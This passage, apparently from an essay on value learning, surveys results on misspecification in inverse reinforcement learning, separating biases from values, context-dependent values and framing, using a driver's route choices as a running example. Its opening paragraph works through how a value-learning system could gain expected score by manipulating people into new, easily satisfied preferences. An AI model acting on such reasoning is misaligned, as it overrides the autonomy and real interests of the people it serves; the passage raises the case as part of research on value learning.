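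A system might manipulate people even if it considers the switching account very unlikely. Suppose it can score 10 on people's ordinary preferences. By manipulating them, it could create new preferences that are easy to satisfy and score 100 on those, while still scoring 9.5 on the old ones. If it gives the new preferences a 1% chance of being the real ones, manipulation has an expected score of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4.

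### How large can the errors be?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which wrong assumptions about behaviour a learner can tolerate. They consider a learner with unlimited data and no restriction on the reward function. If it assumes that people always choose optimally, it can tolerate no error. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more probable, the learned reward will still have the right optimal policies as long as people take the best actions most often. If the reward must also rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about β, which controls how noisy the choices are. The same limit applies if it assumes the maximum causal entropy model.

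This left open whether a small mistake in the model leads to a small or a large mistake in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they are exact opposites. For the usual models, they prove that an arbitrarily small error in any of the following can produce a large error in the reward:

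- the observed behaviour, where no guarantee below a distance of 1 is possible
- the discount factor, where no guarantee below 0.5 is possible
- the probabilities of what each action leads to, where the limit is also 0.5

These are worst cases, and the proofs use rewards that a grounding may exclude. For example, the result about discounting relies on potential-based shaping, which adds terms that cancel under one discount factor but not under another. If the terms are in the thousands, a difference of 0.01 between the discount factors leaves a remainder in the tens. A weighted sum of time and fuel usually cannot reproduce such terms. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the rewards may remove some of the negative results, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction.

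In the example of the city and the highway, small errors in the observed behaviour barely change the estimated weights. If a driver with β = 10 takes the city on 35% of trips instead of 34%, the estimate of her efficiency weight rises from 0.667 to 0.671. Errors in the learner's assumptions about the roads matter more. Suppose her weight is 0.8, and she knows that rush-hour traffic adds two minutes to the city route (0.2 units of efficiency). She takes the city on 31% of trips. A learner that leaves out the two minutes will infer a weight of 0.65, which implies that she accepts a delay of 5.3 minutes to save a litre of fuel, when the true figure is 2.5.

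The reassuring result about β, however, does not carry over to value weights. An unrestricted learner can correct for a wrong β by scaling all its rewards up or down, which doesn't change their ranking. Weights that must sum to one can't be rescaled this way, so a wrong β distorts them, as in the earlier examples.

### Telling mistakes from values

One remedy is to include likely biases in the model. Steinhardt and Evans compared two learners on Alice's nine days. One assumed that she planned optimally, apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. The other treated hyperbolic discounting as only a possibility, and it never reached that conclusion. This worked because the researchers had thought of the right bias beforehand.

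Another remedy is to give more weight to choices that people make carefully. Steinhardt and Evans describe the idea that decisions reflect a person's values better when the person has taken time, consulted experts or tried out the options. A route that the driver planned the evening before might then count for more than a turn she took in heavy traffic. But reflection is also a context, and it may change people's priorities as well as reveal them. *Value System Stability in the Mass Public* (Ciuk, 2011) reports research in which people chose quickly between values, then chose differently when asked to justify their choices.

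Learners can also use evidence other than choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who stays in the game with a very strong hand. She may want to win and think the odds favor her. Or she may want her opponent to win because she hopes to seduce him. In that case, she stays in because she has inferred from his confidence that his cards are even better. She makes the same move in both cases, but we could tell them apart if we could observe her reasoning. Similarly, asking the driver whether she has heard of the new road would prevent the mistake.

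Self-reports are also unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. People's stated reasons are probably more useful for establishing what they knew and which options they considered than for measuring how much weight they give each value.

Feelings are another source of evidence. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children point to one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receive the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five even though they understand the rule. A learner that used only their choices would infer that they prefer fewer treats, but taking their disappointment into account would correct this inference. Sotala also notes that wanting and liking involve different brain processes, and tentatively suggests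 that what people like is closer to what they value.

These remedies sometimes conflict. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfect treatment for addiction existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of imagined situations, but most people would hesitate to say he values it.

### Do people's values hold across situations?

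Psychologists disagree about whether values change with context. Schwartz (2022) lists six features of all values. One is that they transcend specific actions and situations, which sets them apart from norms and attitudes. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives obedience and honesty as examples, since both can matter at work, at school, and with friends or strangers. According to *Psychology and Value*, most psychologists see values this way.

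According to Ciuk, Seligman and Katz argued in 1996 that people may have different value systems for different situations. Seligman, Syme and Gilchrist had earlier asked people to rate values both as guiding principles in their lives and as guiding principles for the environment (*The Role of Values and Ethical Principles in Judgments of Environmental Dilemmas*, 1994). The two sets of ratings related differently to people's judgements about environmental dilemmas.

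If values hold across situations, their weights should stay roughly constant, and context should mainly change the grounding, meaning what serves each value. If people have several value systems, context changes the weights. Choices alone are often not enough to tell whether context changed the grounding or the weights.

Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012), in *One and Not the Same*, found some support for both views. They asked 2,008 adolescents from the majority populations of Israel and Germany to rate four values (achievement, benevolence, conformity and self-direction) separately as a family member, as a student and as a member of their country. Those who rated a value highly in one context tended to rate it highly in the others, with average correlations of 0.42 in Israel and 0.52 in Germany.

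These figures probably understate how stable the values were. Each score came from only three questions, with an average reliability of about 0.65, so even perfectly stable values would have correlated at only about 0.65. But a correlation can be high even when a value's importance changes for everyone, because it measures only people's positions relative to each other. In earlier work by the same group, people rated achievement highly as students, and conformity and benevolence highly as family members.

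Among minority adolescents in Germany, those who rated self-direction highly as members of their ethnic group tended to rate it lower in other contexts, and the same was true of conformity. Measurement error does not easily explain this, because it weakens correlations but does not normally reverse their sign.

Context may also affect which values come to mind. According to *Values psychological perspectives* (2015), values influence choices when something makes them salient, but not necessarily otherwise. In Ciuk's model, how people rate a value depends on its true importance, its salience in the context, and random error. Ciuk found that rankings of values were steadier than ratings, though not completely stable.

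Differences in salience can look just like a change in weights. Suppose the driver always gives time and fuel equal weight when she thinks of both, but on 70% of her business trips she thinks only of time.

| | City, not the highway | Tunnel, not the bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency weight of 0.8 on every business trip | 69% | 96% |
| Equal weights, but fuel comes to mind on 30% of trips | 69% | 88% |

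The choice between the tunnel and the bypass from the earlier example can separate the two explanations, though the choice between the city and the highway can't. A dashboard reminder about fuel could also separate them. If the driver merely forgets about fuel, she would take the highway on most business trips once reminded. If she already has it in mind, the reminder should make little difference.

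### Values that serve other values

The driver may want to go fast only because she wants to be on time. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that a single reward or utility function doesn't show when a person values one thing as a means to another. In the paper's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. A learner might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she wants to avoid the flu. It would then have no basis for predicting what else she would do to stay healthy.

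De Font-Reaulx proposes that an outcome's value is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the chances of other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person values outcome o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of another outcome x, given the person's beliefs.

This offers another explanation of contextual weights. Suppose arriving on time for a meeting is worth 10 to the driver. The city route gives her a 90% chance of arriving on time and the highway 70%, so the city's extra speed is worth 10 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 2. On holiday she has no meeting, so the same speed is worth nothing. A learner that includes "efficiency" as a value will infer a lower weight for it on holiday, although she ultimately wants the same things on both trips.

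The two accounts make different predictions if someone postpones the meeting by an hour. A learner whose weights depend on the trip's purpose will predict that she hurries as usual. If speed matters only because of the meeting, she will probably take the highway.

De Font-Reaulx's criticism applies more to how researchers usually define rewards than to inverse reinforcement learning itself. Researchers can set up a Markov decision process that rewards only the final outcome, here being on time, and treats speed as a means to it. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning has the tools for this. It is harder to find out which outcomes people want for their own sake, because the same choices may fit several answers. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do when someone, such as a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless, values a means because of a false belief.

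### Reasons and frames

Some circumstances give people a good reason to choose differently, while others influence their choices without giving a reason. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who declines the last apple in a bowl but would take one if there were two. The guest's choices violate a standard rule of consistent choice, but they make sense because taking the last apple is rude.

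The psychologists Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson studied effects that are harder to justify. They found, for instance, that a trade-off looks more attractive to people who have just seen worse ones. If the driver has recently turned down detours that take 20 minutes for each litre saved, one that takes eight may seem worthwhile. She can't learn from the earlier offers whether saving a litre is worth eight minutes, so most people would call them a frame rather than a reason to accept the detour.

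The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed counting one option as clearly better than a second only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the frame. When choices conflict, they leave the comparison unresolved unless there is evidence that the person misunderstood one of the situations.

For value weights, this means using separate weights for circumstances that count as reasons and a range of weights for frames. Suppose the driver's efficiency weight on business is 0.8 when her navigation app lists travel times first and 0.6 when it lists fuel use first. She would accept a detour of up to 2.5 minutes per litre of fuel saved when travel times come first, and up to 6.7 when fuel use comes first. Apart from random errors, we can say that she prefers a detour of two minutes per litre to the faster route and rejects one of ten. At five minutes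 per litre, her choice depends on the layout, so her preference is unclear.

Somebody still has to decide which circumstances are frames, and this is another of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The order of items on a screen is easy to classify, but a manager's presence is harder. If the driver goes faster whenever her manager is in the car, she may be giving in to pressure, or she may think it considerate not to waste a colleague's time. One could ask her whether, looking back, she would want those trips to count as evidence of her values.
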